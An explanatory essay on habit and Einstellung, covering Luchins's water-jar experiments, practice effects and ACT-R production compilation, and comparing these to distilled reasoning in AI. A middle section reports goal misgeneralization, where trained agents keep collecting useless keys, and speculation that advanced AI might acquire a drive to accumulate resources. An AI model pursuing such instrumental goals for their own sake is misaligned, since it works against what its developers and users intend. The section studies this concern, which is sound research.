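# Einstellung, proceduralization and tacit expertise as human precedents for compiled reasoning in AI

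## What does it mean for a procedure to outlive its reasons?

People who reason their way to a method and then practise it usually stop repeating the reasoning. Psychologists have written about this change since the nineteenth century, mostly as habit and skill. It usually helps people, but they can keep using a method after the circumstances that justified it have changed. The same problem now matters in artificial intelligence, where developers train language models to immediately give answers that the models once reached by writing out their reasoning.

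Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, describe a driver who changes jobs after years at the same workplace and, with her mind elsewhere, takes the road to her old office. Suppose that in her first week at the old job she compared the possible roads and chose one. That comparison was deliberation, which is step-by-step reasoning towards a choice at the time of choosing. The road was the right one because of where the office stood, which junctions jammed at eight o'clock, and her goal of getting to work on time. The facts and goals that made a procedure the right one to follow when someone adopted it are its rationale. After some months she drove the route without comparing roads. It had become a compiled procedure, a fast response that a person first reaches by deliberation and that later runs without repeating it. The word "compiled"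 comes from computing, where a compiler translates a program once, in advance, so that the machine doesn't have to interpret it at every run.

The psychologist William James described this slip in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1890. He had returned to Paris after ten years and became lost in thought on the street where he had once attended school. When he noticed his surroundings again, he was on the stairs of a house many streets away, where he had lived in his schooldays. More recently, *Old habits die hard*, by Walker, Thomas and Verplanken, followed workers at a British environmental charity as its headquarters moved to another town. Among those who changed how they travelled, the old habit weakened at once but did not vanish, and it kept weakening over the following weeks.

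A person can repeat a choice without having compiled it. As Wang and Monterosso point out, she may remember what she decided last week and judge that thinking it through again is not worth the effort. An onlooker could not tell this from a compiled choice, but the two depend on different kinds of memory. Patients with amnesia, who have great trouble forming new memories of facts and events, can still acquire habits normally.

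### Four situations that look alike

The claim that a procedure has outlived its reasons can mean at least four things, which are easily confused. The driver example can illustrate all four.

- A better method exists. A bypass opens that would save her ten minutes, and she keeps to the old road, which still gets her to work.
- The method has stopped working. A bridge on her route closes, and she drives up to the barrier.
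- The goal has lost its value. She has changed jobs. The route works as well as ever, and takes her to a building she has no wish to reach.
- She can no longer say why she uses the method. A passenger asks why she always turns left at the church. She once had a reason, a school whose traffic she wanted to avoid, and it has gone from her mind.

The closed bridge and the change of jobs both make the old drive pointless, but for different reasons, and researchers on animal learning test for the two separately. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed only if it responds both to changes in whether it still causes its result and to changes in what that result is worth. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* gives an example of the first kind of change. A tourist works out once how to reach a city centre and reuses the route on later visits, until a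 metro station closes. The tourist wants to reach the centre as much as before, but the route no longer works.

None of the four implies another. A method can stop working when nothing better is available (the only bridge has closed), and a goal can lose its value while the method remains the best way of reaching it. A procedure can also remain sound after people forget the reason for it, and the left turn at the church may still be the best route. James noticed that few men can say offhand which sock they put on first, and that he could not say which way his own door swung, although his hand never made a mistake. His examples concern losing track of what one does rather than why, but they still give a reason not to treat a person's inability to explain a procedure as evidence that it is a bad one.

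People can also keep performing an action after its goal has gone, even when they know what the action leads to. In *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018) had 23 volunteers learn by trial and error which of two keys to press when shown one fruit in order to win another. Before each later block of trials, the researchers announced that two of the six prize fruits would now lose them points, and checked that the volunteers could identify those two. The volunteers then had 1.5 seconds per trial to press or hold back. They pressed for the penalized fruits on a median of 5 trials out of 72, and one person did so 47 times. Afterwards, the median score on a test of which fruits and keys went with which prizes was 100%. The median slip rate was low, and the researchers set the short time limit to provoke slips, so the experiment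 shows only that such slips can happen despite full knowledge.

These distinctions matter because each line of research has mostly studied one of the four situations. The water-jar puzzles, the classic experiments on Einstellung (the tendency of a practised or familiar method to block a better one), chiefly concern a better method that goes unused. Experiments that make a reward worthless concern the lost goal, and studies of what experts can report about their own judgement concern the missing reason. Organizations can get into all four situations at once. People who copy a ritual or a recipe may never have known the reason for it. A finding about one situation needs further argument before it supports a claim about another. For example, showing that experts cannot explain their decisions does not show that they would keep making them after the decisions stopped working.

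### What compilation buys

People compile their methods because deliberation takes effort. James thought nobody was more miserable than the person in whom "nothing is habitual but indecision" and who has to deliberate over every cigar and every cup. The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead said, in a remark collected by the University of St Andrews, that civilization advances as people become able to perform more of its important operations without thinking about them. Compilation can also protect a good decision from worse reasoning later. Wang and Monterosso give the example of a runner whose morning coffee is her cue to put on her running shoes, so she may never consider that she is not in the mood.

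Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, turned the trade-off into a rule. Their model agent has two ways of valuing an action. It can look up a stored estimate built from past rewards, which is quick but adapts slowly when the world changes. Or it can work through the action's consequences, which takes a time *τ* and, by assumption, gives the right answer. The cost of deliberating is the reward the agent could have earned meanwhile, that is, its average reward per unit of time, *R*, multiplied by *τ*. The benefit is what the model calls the value of perfect information, *VPI*: the improvement the agent can expect from learning the action's true value. Only information that would change the choice counts towards it. The agent deliberates about an action *a* when

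*VPI*(*a*) > *R* × *τ*

and otherwise relies on the stored estimate. If rewards arrive at two points a second and thinking takes three seconds, thinking has to promise a gain of more than six points.

Practice shifts this balance by making the stored estimates more certain. Further thought becomes less likely to change the choice, and at some point deliberation is no longer worthwhile. Rats behave in roughly this way. Early in training they pause at the fork of a maze and look from one option to the other before choosing, and after long training they do so much less.

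The rule also shows how a sensible policy can produce the driver's mistake. The agent must calculate the benefit of thinking from its stored estimates, since consulting the slow process first would defeat the purpose. Keramati and colleagues note that a spoken instruction may reach only the slow process, leaving the stored estimates, and therefore the calculated benefit of thinking, unchanged. Similarly, the driver knows she has changed jobs, but after years on the old road she has no doubt about the next turn, so she doesn't stop to think about it.

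Most of the time this does no harm, because the compiled procedure suits the current goal. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) concluded, partly from a new analysis of data on action slips, that habitual responses come to mind whatever a person's goals are, but that people can perform them as part of pursuing a goal. Someone watching the car on an ordinary morning couldn't tell whether the driver had her destination in mind until something changed.

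### Means and ends in AI systems

AI developers face a similar trade-off between speed and deliberation. One of their responses is distillation, which means training a model to reproduce outputs that took more computation, more context or a stronger model to make. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer without writing out its reasoning. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 94% to about 92% with an eighth of the text, but on a graph-colouring puzzle it fell from 92% to 12%.

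Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, worry about a more serious version of the driver's slip, which involves two kinds of goal. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for what it leads to. An intrinsic goal, or terminal goal, is one that the agent values for its own sake, as defined in AISafety.info's *what is instrumental convergence*. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Eating vegetables is an end in itself if she likes the taste, but a means if she does it for her health, in which case she may even dislike them.

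A system that is rewarded in training for doing something useful may come to pursue it for its own sake, and keep doing so where it no longer serves the original purpose. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, gives the example of accumulating resources, which helps with so many tasks that a system might develop a drive to do it regardless of the task. He and two colleagues each guessed the probability that goals of this kind, or other stand-ins for what training rewards, would feature prominently in a hypothetical advanced system. They guessed 50%, 80% and 50%, but described themselves as extremely uncertain, not least because the intended goals would also earn high reward in training.

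A system can learn the wrong goals even when its rewards are well specified. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates the "outer" problem of specifying rewards well from the inner alignment problem of ensuring that the system learns desirable goals. The training algorithm favours whatever produces low error on the training cases and is easy to learn. If a means and its end always occur together in those cases, differences in error do not favour learning the end over the means. Marklund and colleagues study a related problem, in which a system infers its rewards from human choices and mistakes people's means for their ends. In their simplest example, when the real end is valuable but slow to recur, even slight confusion between the two leads the agent to stop permanently at the halfway stage, which is the worst available outcome by the human's own standard.

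A maze game illustrates the concern. The agent is rewarded for opening chests, and each chest takes a key, so keys have instrumental value but, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes, no intrinsic value. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where picking up every key was a good policy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were of no use. It is not obvious what the agent had learned. The detours look like the pursuit of a goal, but the agent also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys displayed in the corner of the screen as its inventory, which looks more like a reaction to the sight of a key.

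Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried something similar with a language model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached its destination in all 100 runs. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. This is weaker evidence that a means had become an end, because the researchers had not trained the model on the locked door, and their prompt explained what keys and doors were, which may itself have led the model to pursue the key.

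The driver's slip falls short of the alignment concern because she does not want to be at the old office. Wang and Monterosso observe that she corrects her course without a struggle as soon as she notices. They contrast her with a relapsing smoker who realizes the trip is to buy cigarettes but keeps going because the cigarette is still attractive. An AI system that was only running a compiled procedure should behave like the driver, and a reminder or some time to think might be enough to correct it. A system that had acquired the means as an intrinsic goal would be closer to the smoker, and extra time to think could make it better at achieving that goal. Much of the human evidence on practice is about failures like the driver's.

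All of that evidence is about people, and only experiments on models can show whether the analogy to AI holds. The driver compiled her route over months of repetition and could still deliberate about it. Developers distil a model by adjusting its parameters on a set of examples, and the distilled model may no longer be able to reason its way to the answer. If the analogy holds, the model should fail on altered problems that it could solve by reasoning, and should recover when it has room to reason again.

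## What did the water-jar experiments show?

Psychologists were giving people altered problems of this kind long before language models existed. The best-known come from experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, and they need only simple arithmetic. The solver has three unmarked jars, unlimited water and a quantity to measure out. Suppose jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solver fills B, pours off enough to fill A, which leaves 106, and then pours off enough to fill C twice, which leaves 100. The method is therefore B − A − 2C. In the next problem the jars hold 14, 163 and 25, the target is 99, and the same method works (163 − 14 − 50). It also works on the following three problems. Psychologists call these five "set problems" because they establish the mental set.

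The solver then gets jars of 23, 49 and 3, with a target of 20. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but so does filling A and pouring from it into C once, since 23 − 3 = 20. The experimenter uses this kind of problem, called a critical problem, to see which method the solver picks. After two critical problems, Luchins gave an extinction problem, meant to break the habit, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The practised method, B − A − 2C, gives 42, and only A − C gives 25. The series ends with two more critical problems.

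A critical problem is like the new bypass, which the driver can ignore because the old route to work is still open, while an extinction problem is like the closed bridge, which forces the driver to change routes. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* makes the same distinction between optional and forced switches. From a young age, people are good at forced switches when someone tells them to switch or they learn that the old strategy has failed. Optional switches are harder because the old strategy still works.

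### Luchins's results

The idea came from unpublished experiments that Karl Zener and Karl Duncker ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that Luchins extended it to thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling. In one group of college freshmen, 77% of the answers to the first two critical problems used the long method. More than 60% of the answers to the last two still did, although anyone who had solved the extinction problem had just used the short method. *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) notes that control groups, which skipped the set problems, used the simpler method.

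The effect was so large that one of Luchins's thesis examiners did not believe it. In *On Being Wertheimer's Student*, Luchins recalled that the examiner thought the critical ratios (the difference between two groups divided by its standard error) were impossibly big. Luchins's adviser challenged the examiner to pick a class and watch, so Luchins ran the experiment in one of the examiner's own large classes. A show of hands indicated that most of the students had used the roundabout method, but the examiner still insisted that some uncontrolled variable was at work. At the defence, a statistician on the committee remarked that weighing an elephant with gram weights gives large numbers.

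Luchins thought that repetition produced a blind attitude, and wrote that his subjects had "lost the possibility of a free genuine view of the task". He attributed this to special factors in the situation rather than to a general human tendency, so it made sense to look for situations that would prevent it. In one variation, his subjects wrote "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem. Crooks and McNeil report that this warning made students less likely to rely on the practised method.

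Other measures were less effective. Abraham and Edith Luchins tried again in 1950, in one version giving people real jars and fluid instead of numbers on paper. Shulman describes the results as not very successful. The Luchinses suspected that people had brought along their usual attitudes to arithmetic and problem solving. In the opening of their article, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, they call earlier preventive measures quite ineffective on the whole. They worried about what happens when "instead of the individual mastering the habit, the habit masters the individual". In *Einstellung defused* (2011), Vallee-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn were more hopeful about letting people interact with the task.

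### How much practice does it take?

Luchins also claimed that the number of set problems, beyond the first, made no difference, but he never gave systematic evidence for this. Crooks and McNeil tested the claim with 81 American undergraduates, after excluding 16 who already knew the puzzles and 10 because of errors during the session. They randomly assigned the students to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 set problems, then gave everyone Luchins's two critical problems, the extinction problem and two more critical problems. They told the students to work as quickly as possible while staying accurate.

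| Set problems | Students | Short method on both early critical problems | Solved the extinction problem | Short method on both late critical problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 76% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 9 | 22% | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | 11 | 27% | 100% | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 20 | 16 | 12% | 75% | 38% |
| 40 | 14 | 7% | 43% | 29% |

Crooks and McNeil do not list the group sizes, but only the sizes shown here fit their percentages and totals. The groups are so small that the 7% in the bottom row is one student, and the difference between one set problem and five is not meaningful. The last column is less certain than the others because its percentages add up to 52 students, while the paper's text gives 44.

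The evidence for an overall trend is much stronger. Crooks and McNeil estimated that each additional set problem divided the odds of using the short method on both early critical problems by 1.16. For the extinction problem, the factor was 1.10 and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048). So Luchins was wrong that the amount of practice hardly matters, although on the early critical problems most of the decline came with the first set problem.

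Results on the extinction problem followed a different pattern. Every student who had practised on five or ten set problems solved it, even though no one in the ten-problem group had used the short method on both early critical problems. Failures became common only with longer practice. After forty set problems, 8 of 14 students failed the extinction problem, which 20 of 21 unpractised students had solved. Students began to miss a shorter method after almost no practice, but it took a good deal more before they often failed to replace a method that no longer worked.

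Tiredness or boredom might account for some of this, since the students with forty set problems had worked for longer. Crooks and McNeil thought this unlikely to matter much, because the difference in total time was never more than half an hour and students solved their fortieth set problem significantly faster than their first. This is evidence against tiredness, but bored people can also work quickly, and Crooks and McNeil accept that a future study should control for time on task.

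They also tested whether flexibility would return with further practice. Several theories of skill hold that practice eventually makes a method automatic, which frees attention for noticing what is new about a problem. One of these theories predicts that flexibility will fall at first and then recover. In an earlier study, babies who kept reaching for a toy in its old hiding place showed this pattern, and began to recover after only six to eleven trials. The students showed no recovery within forty problems. Perhaps a method with several steps needs far more practice, or perhaps people need a prompt, such as Luchins's warning, before they use their spare attention.

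Older data from Japan also show that the amount of practice matters. *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), whose title means roughly "fifteen years of change in students of the same faculty on the same problem", compares science students who solved four, two or no set problems. In 1988, 69% of those with no set problems used a short method on both critical problems, compared with 43% of those with two and about 22% of those with four. In 2003 the figures were 43%, 6% and 3%. The article also identifies two flaws in Luchins's original series that the Japanese students' version did not have. His first set problem can also be solved by B − 9C (127 − 27 = 100), and one of his critical problems asks for 18 units when C holds 3, so filling C six times is enough.

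Luchins's controls, who had not practised the long method, routinely used the short one. But about a quarter of Crooks and McNeil's unpractised students did not use it on both early critical problems, and in the unpractised Japanese groups between 31% and 57% did not. Some people who use the long method after practice would therefore not have used the short one even without practice. The effect of practice has to be measured against a control group, because a count of long solutions alone would exaggerate it.

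### Blindness or economy?

Shulman criticized the task in 1951 because a person who has learned the long method can solve a critical problem with it in a few seconds, and would probably lose time by looking for a shorter one. Students given forty set problems averaged 18 seconds on the last one. Suppose the long method takes that long, the short one would take 8 seconds, and finding it would take 30. The search then saves time only if the solver uses the short method on more than three problems. Luchins's series has five problems on which the short method works, but the solver doesn't know that they are coming or that a shorter method exists.

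Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, turned this objection into a theory. They reconstructed the data from Luchins's various conditions and fitted a resource-rational model, in which people make the best use of limited time and mental effort. In the model, people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, avoid demanding thinking, and learn which solutions have tended to work. When Binz and Schulz removed any one of these three principles, the model could no longer reproduce all of Luchins's findings. They conclude that the shortest solution is not necessarily the best once the effort of finding it is included.

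*Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) describes a model of the same family, and its central equation is short enough to work through. The probability of choosing an option *a* is

*P*(*a*) = *P*₀(*a*) × exp(*β* × *U*(*a*)) / *Z*

Here *P*₀(*a*) is the prior, the probability of choosing *a* without any thought, and *U*(*a*) is how much *a* is worth to the person. *β* measures the resources available for thinking, such as time, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. When *β* is zero, the person follows the prior. As *β* grows, the choice depends more on what the options are worth.

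Suppose practice has made the long method 19 times as likely as the short one before the solver does any thinking, and the short one is worth one point more. With *β* at 1, the solver uses the long method 87% of the time. With four times the resources, that falls to 26%. If lighter practice had made the initial odds only 3 to 1, the solver would use the long method about half the time with *β* at 1. The same equation therefore predicts the effects of both practice and hurry. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* reports an experiment, without water jars, in which participants drifted towards prior choices as the time for each decision shrank, as predicted. A version of the model without a prior fitted the data significantly worse.

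Research on planning offers further support. *Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning* reports two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, in which a model based on two kinds of mental effort accounted for people's good choices, bad choices and reaction times. These were the effort of keeping a problem's details in mind and the effort of switching from one way of representing the problem to another.

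But a model can fit people's choices well without showing that the choices were sensible, because a strong enough prior will reproduce almost any amount of persistence with a familiar method. The disagreement is over whether people choose not to look for a better method or look and fail to see it. Luchins's three-word warning suggests that they choose not to look, since it would hardly help someone who was unable to find the short method.

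Other evidence favours the second account. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* summarizes work in which people thought aloud while searching for an alternative solution to a water-jar problem, and they kept starting with the wrong jar. Eye-tracking suggests that people who never find the better method keep attending to the parts of the old one. Chess players have shown something similar. The failures on the extinction problem are also hard to reconcile with the economy account. Repeating a method that yields 42 when the target is 25 saves a solver no effort, unless she would rather give up than think about the problem.

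Shulman had watched ten rats learn to run up a short path to food. He then used a harness to make them take a long zig-zag path about fifty times. After he removed the harness, they still took the long path far more often than before. This is hard to explain as a way to avoid searching, because they had already found the short path. They may have learned from the harness that the short path was no longer open to them.

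The two accounts may also both be right about different problems. Economy fits the early critical problems, where sticking to the old method wastes a few seconds at most. It fits the extinction problem badly, and heavy practice did the most harm relative to light practice on that problem. The instructions matter as well. Crooks and McNeil asked for speed and accuracy, so a student who used the long method quickly and correctly did what they asked. *Mind the Trap*, a study of whether mindfulness practice reduces rigidity, told participants to find the simplest and shortest solution, so using the long method there was a mistake.

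### Hurry, scarcity and the kind of method

If people stick to the long method to save effort, they should do so more when time is short and less when the long method is penalized. The first prediction has held up well. Luchins found that people stuck to the long method more under time pressure. Milton Rokeach varied how long people had between seeing a problem and writing down their solution, and the groups with the least time gave the most rigid answers. But these results don't distinguish the two accounts, since hurry could equally narrow what people notice.

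The second prediction is a better test. In *The Effects of Perceptual Cues and Extrinsic Motivation on Creative Problem Solving*, Malter told 104 marketing students that they worked at a campus clinic and had to measure out flu vaccine with three unmarked vials. Some had one minute per problem and others had the standard two and a half. Some were also told that they had 543 cc of vaccine in total, exactly enough if they always used the most economical solution. With vials of 23, 49 and 3, for example, the short method uses less vaccine because it starts by filling the 23, while the long method starts by filling the 49. Half of the students saw scale drawings of the vials.

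Time pressure alone produced an Einstellung effect of 54%, which rose to 62% with the drawings. Limited vaccine alone produced 32%, which fell to 17% with the drawings. When students had both pressures or neither, the effect was between 28% and 42%. Time pressure clearly increased the effect. Scarcity alone did not clearly reduce it, because 32% falls within that range and each of the eight groups had only about 13 students. Scarcity does seem to have helped when students could also see the sizes of the vials. The announcement about the vaccine may explain that result in two ways, since it gave students a reason to economize and also told them that economical solutions existed.

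Mental set also varies with what people learn from the set problems. In *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set*, Sovansky Winter and Ohlsson found that people who relied on a specific algorithm, such as B − A − 2C, showed more mental set than those who relied on general heuristics, such as starting from the jar closest to the target. On the problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, that heuristic would lead straight to the 23 jar. They note that the specific algorithm may well be more accurate as long as the problems stay the same. Their finding is a correlation, so it is possible that flexible people prefer general strategies and would have escaped the set anyway.

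### A poor test of personality

Around 1950 many psychologists began using the water jars to measure how rigid a person was. Shulman lists several of these studies. One linked Einstellung to signs of limited imagination in people's responses to inkblots. Another compared secure and insecure people, and found that only insecure people failed to solve the extinction problem.

Scheier (1951), in *A Factorial Analysis of Some Tests of Rigidity*, thought that such work conflated two things. In Luchins's task, a few minutes of practice create the set, and a person who sees what the new problem requires can do it at once. Other tests of rigidity ask people to write the letter "e" backwards, or to read a clock face whose numbers run the wrong way. In these tests, the habit is years old, and people know what they should do but find it hard. Scheier called the second kind disposition rigidity and distinguished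 it from the set that an experimenter induces. He agreed with the psychologists Raymond Cattell and Tiner that "rigidity" covered several different processes. Luchins himself had asked whether there was any general factor of rigidity in all or much of a person's behaviour.

Even within the water-jar task, measures of rigidity do not always agree. Robert Harris put people under stress by treating them coldly, setting them an unsolvable problem, or telling them that a personality test had revealed strong neurotic tendencies. The stressed people took longer than an unstressed group to solve the extinction problem, but they used the long method no more often on the critical problem.

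## How does practice turn reasoning into a procedure?

Luchins's students settled on B − A − 2C after only a few problems. Explaining why a method sticks so quickly requires a theory of how practice changes memory. The American psychologist John Anderson published one of the most detailed in 1982 and built it into ACT*, a computer model of human thinking. Its successor, ACT-R, includes a revised version of the theory.

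Psychologists divided skill learning into three stages: a slow, error-prone cognitive stage, an intermediate associative stage, and a fast, accurate autonomous stage. Anderson later explained these stages by a change in the kind of knowledge people use, according to *Production Compilation* (Taatgen and Lee, 2003). A beginner relies on declarative knowledge, which consists of facts she can retrieve from memory and usually state, such as the steps of a recipe. She acts on these facts using production rules, which are if-then rules that trigger an action when their conditions match the current situation. At first her rules are very general, such as "if I have a task to do, recall the next instruction" and "if I have recalled an instruction, carry it out". Working this way is slow because she retrieves facts one at a time, and it fails when she can't recall the right one.

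With practice, people form rules specific to a task through a process that Anderson called knowledge compilation. It has two parts. Composition merges rules that fire one after another into a single rule. Proceduralization builds a fact into a rule, so that people no longer have to retrieve it.

Anderson later abandoned this mechanism because he had too little evidence for it and it gave models too many chances to learn faulty rules, which could send them into endless loops or make them stop too early. Taatgen and Anderson brought back a more restricted version in 2002, called production compilation, which does both jobs in one step. In ACT-R, a rule can request at most one fact from memory. When one rule requests a fact and the next rule uses it, production compilation joins the two rules, deletes the request and the condition that checks for the retrieved fact, and writes the fact into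 the new rule.

Taatgen and Lee illustrate this with adding three numbers. One rule retrieves the sum of the first two numbers from memory, a second retrieves the sum of that result and the third number, and a third gives the answer. Practice on 1, 2 and 3 can eventually merge all three rules into "if the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 6". The new rule works only for that sum, so we would expect people to acquire such rules only for sums that come up often. Taatgen and Lee suggest that people probably have one for 1 + 2 + 3 but not for 9 + 3 + 4.

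### A telephone number that changes

Suppose that Ben often telephones Ann. He starts with two general rules.

- Rule 1: If the goal is to call someone, request that person's number from memory.
- Rule 2: If the goal is to call someone and memory has supplied the number, dial it.

After enough calls, production compilation gives him a third.

- Compiled rule: If the goal is to call Ann, dial 555 0142.

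Then Ann changes her number, and Ben memorizes the new one. But the compiled rule still contains the old number, 555 0142, and fires without retrieving a number from memory, so Ben dials the old one.

Proceduralization causes the mistake. Composition alone would have given Ben a rule such as "if the goal is to call someone and that person's number is N, dial N". That rule still retrieves the number from memory, so Ben would have dialled the new one. The rule stops depending on memory when 555 0142 replaces N. In ACT*, composition and proceduralization were separate steps, so a model could merge two rules and still retrieve the fact. Production compilation removes the retrieval whenever it merges two rules that a retrieval connects.

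Lee and Taatgen, in *Multitasking as Skill Acquisition*, give a similar example from a computer game. A beginner recalls the instruction to press Enter before pressing it, while a practised player has a single rule that presses Enter at the right point. They describe this change as automatic and below conscious control. If they are right, Ben can't decide to keep the link to his memory.

The compiled rule keeps part of its rationale, because its condition includes the goal of calling Ann. Ben therefore won't dial her number when he wants to call his dentist. The rule no longer contains the fact that made those digits correct. It also never included his reason for calling her, so he can't use it to judge whether the call is still worth making.

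### How the new rule takes over

A compiled rule has to compete with the rules that produced it. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, argued that the standard theory of problem solving needed some measure of strength to explain why practice helps, and why the same person may solve the same problem differently on different occasions. In ACT-R, the strength of a rule is its utility, an estimate of how well things turn out when the rule fires. After a reward, the model updates the utility as follows:

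*U* ← *U* + *α*(*R* − *U*)

Here *U* is the rule's utility, *R* is the reward, and *α* is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap between *U* and *R* that each update closes. *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the ACT-R tutorial, gives 0.2 as the default for *α*. The reward applies to all the rules that fired recently, so a rule can get credit for a result that came several steps later.

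A new compiled rule normally starts with a utility of zero. If Rule 1 has a utility of 10, the new rule has almost no chance of firing and so cannot earn rewards of its own. ACT-R therefore strengthens the new rule each time the model re-creates it, which happens when the two old rules fire in sequence again. In these updates, *R* is the utility of the parent, Rule 1. Each update closes a fifth of the gap, so the compiled rule's utility goes from 0 to 2, then to 3.6, then to 4.88, and reaches about 8.9 after ten updates. *Proceduralization in ACT-R* describes an earlier version in which a new rule also started at a disadvantage, because it took its starting values from its parents with a penalty added to its cost. In that version, re-creating the rule did not change those values.

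The choice between rules is noisy, so the compiled rule is occasionally chosen before its utility has caught up. From then on it receives its own rewards, and its speed gives it an advantage, because the fuller form of the equation in *Introduction to ACT R* subtracts from *R* the time between the rule firing and the reward. Suppose getting through to Ann is worth 12 and Rule 1 fires two seconds before she answers. Its utility will settle at 10. The compiled rule skips the retrieval, so it might fire only 1.5 seconds before she answers, and its utility will settle at 10.5.

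When Ann changes her number, Ben updates the fact, but this does not change any utility. The compiled rule still has a slightly higher utility than Rule 1, so it will probably fire. If reaching a stranger counts as a reward of zero, the compiled rule's utility then falls from 10.5 to 8.1. Rule 1 did not fire, so its utility stays at 10, and next time Ben will probably look up the number in his memory. In this theory, the bad result corrects the habit, rather than the knowledge that the number has changed. If the mistake has no noticeable result, perhaps because Ann's old line still takes messages, Ben may keep making it. Keramati and colleagues' model had a similar weakness, since an instruction could leave the stored estimates unchanged.

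Ben can recover because compilation never deletes the parent rules. But the slow route needs facts as well as rules, and in ACT-R a fact becomes harder to retrieve when a person stops using it. Ben still uses Rules 1 and 2 regularly when he calls other people. He doesn't retrieve Ann's number from memory while he relies on the compiled rule, so in time he might find it hard to tell someone else the number. This is one possible reason skilled people lose the ability to describe what they do.

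### A test with air traffic control

Taatgen and Lee tested production compilation on a simplified air traffic control game. Players accept planes from a queue, move them through three holding levels and land them on one of four runways. They gain 50 points for each landing, and lose 100 when a plane runs out of fuel and 10 when they break a rule. The model began with the instructions stored as facts and with general rules for following instructions, but no rules specific to the game. Taatgen and Lee kept all of ACT-R's default settings and compared the model with 65 undergraduates over ten trials of ten minutes each.

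They measured the match with *r*², the square of the correlation, which has a maximum of 1. It was 0.97 for the number of planes landed, 0.98 for the time taken to land a plane, 0.91 for the time taken to accept one from the queue, and 0.87 for the timing of keystrokes during landings. The model was much slower than the students at moving planes between levels. At first it performed better than they did, probably because it started with the location of everything on the screen and a reasonably efficient strategy.

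The high *r*² values for overall speed are weaker evidence than they look. A high *r*² shows that two curves have a similar shape, and almost any model that improves quickly and then levels off will resemble a human learning curve. The keystrokes are a harder test because the model also had to predict which ones were slow.

The data also can't show what happens when a compiled rule stops being correct, because the weather was always good. Lee and Taatgen list the full rules, under which a DC-10 may use a short runway only if the wind is below 40 knots and the runway is dry or wet. In the students' trials, the runways were always dry and the wind never exceeded 20 knots, so every plane except a 747 could use a short runway. A student could play for 100 minutes without needing to check the wind or the runway's condition.

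Taatgen and Lee describe how a faulty rule could develop in such a game. A player remembers landing a DC-10 on the short runway, does the same again, and compiles this into the rule "if you have to land a DC-10, land it on the short runway". They blame the player's strategy of reusing old successes rather than compilation itself. That seems a fair account of where the error begins, but compilation also removes the step where the player might have remembered a different landing, in worse weather.

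Players had to land planes into the wind, and the wind direction changed during the trials. Lee and Taatgen looked at how long players took after each change to land a plane in the new direction. Their original model checked the wind as a fixed step in the landing routine. They then built a model that checked it in spare moments, such as while the cursor was moving. It could do this only after it had compiled the steps around the check. The new model matched the players' times much more closely, especially in the first three trials. So if a task keeps giving people a reason to look for changes, practice may help them notice those changes by freeing time to look.

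### Building sticks and water jars

Lovett and Anderson studied how methods compete using the building sticks task, which is similar to the water jar task. The player sees three sticks on a screen and has to make a target length by adding and subtracting them. Suppose the sticks are 7, 40 and 84 units long and the target is 70. The overshoot strategy starts with the longest stick and subtracts, giving 84 − 7 − 7 = 70. The undershoot strategy starts with the 40-unit stick and adds, which gives 68 after four 7s and 75 after five, so it never reaches 70.

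Lovett and Anderson (1995), in *Making heads or tails out of selecting problem-solving strategies*, studied how people learn which of two strategies succeeds more often and how this affects their later choices. Their longer 1996 paper examined how past success and the problem at hand together influence those choices. When the problem is to match a target length using sticks, people tend to start with the stick closest in length to the target. This tactic is called hill climbing because each step is the one that brings them closest to the goal.

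*Task representation and individual differences affect strategy selection and problem-solving performance* (2025) shows both influences. It repeated a later study by Lovett and Christian Schunn with 144 students and analyzed data from 100 of them. Each student solved 80 training problems. For some students, one strategy solved 70% of the problems, and for the others each strategy solved half. The two groups made similar choices before training. Afterwards, the odds of choosing the more successful strategy were about 1.6 times as high in the first group, the kind of shift utility learning predicts.

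The students were slower to give up a misleading cue. In half of the conditions, starting with the stick closest to the target was right only 50% of the time. After 80 problems, students in these conditions still relied on closeness, but less than students for whom it was a good guide. Most seem to have relied on it a little, and their individual results did not split into students who had dropped the cue and students who still used it. This looks more like gradual adjustment than a decision to see the problem differently.

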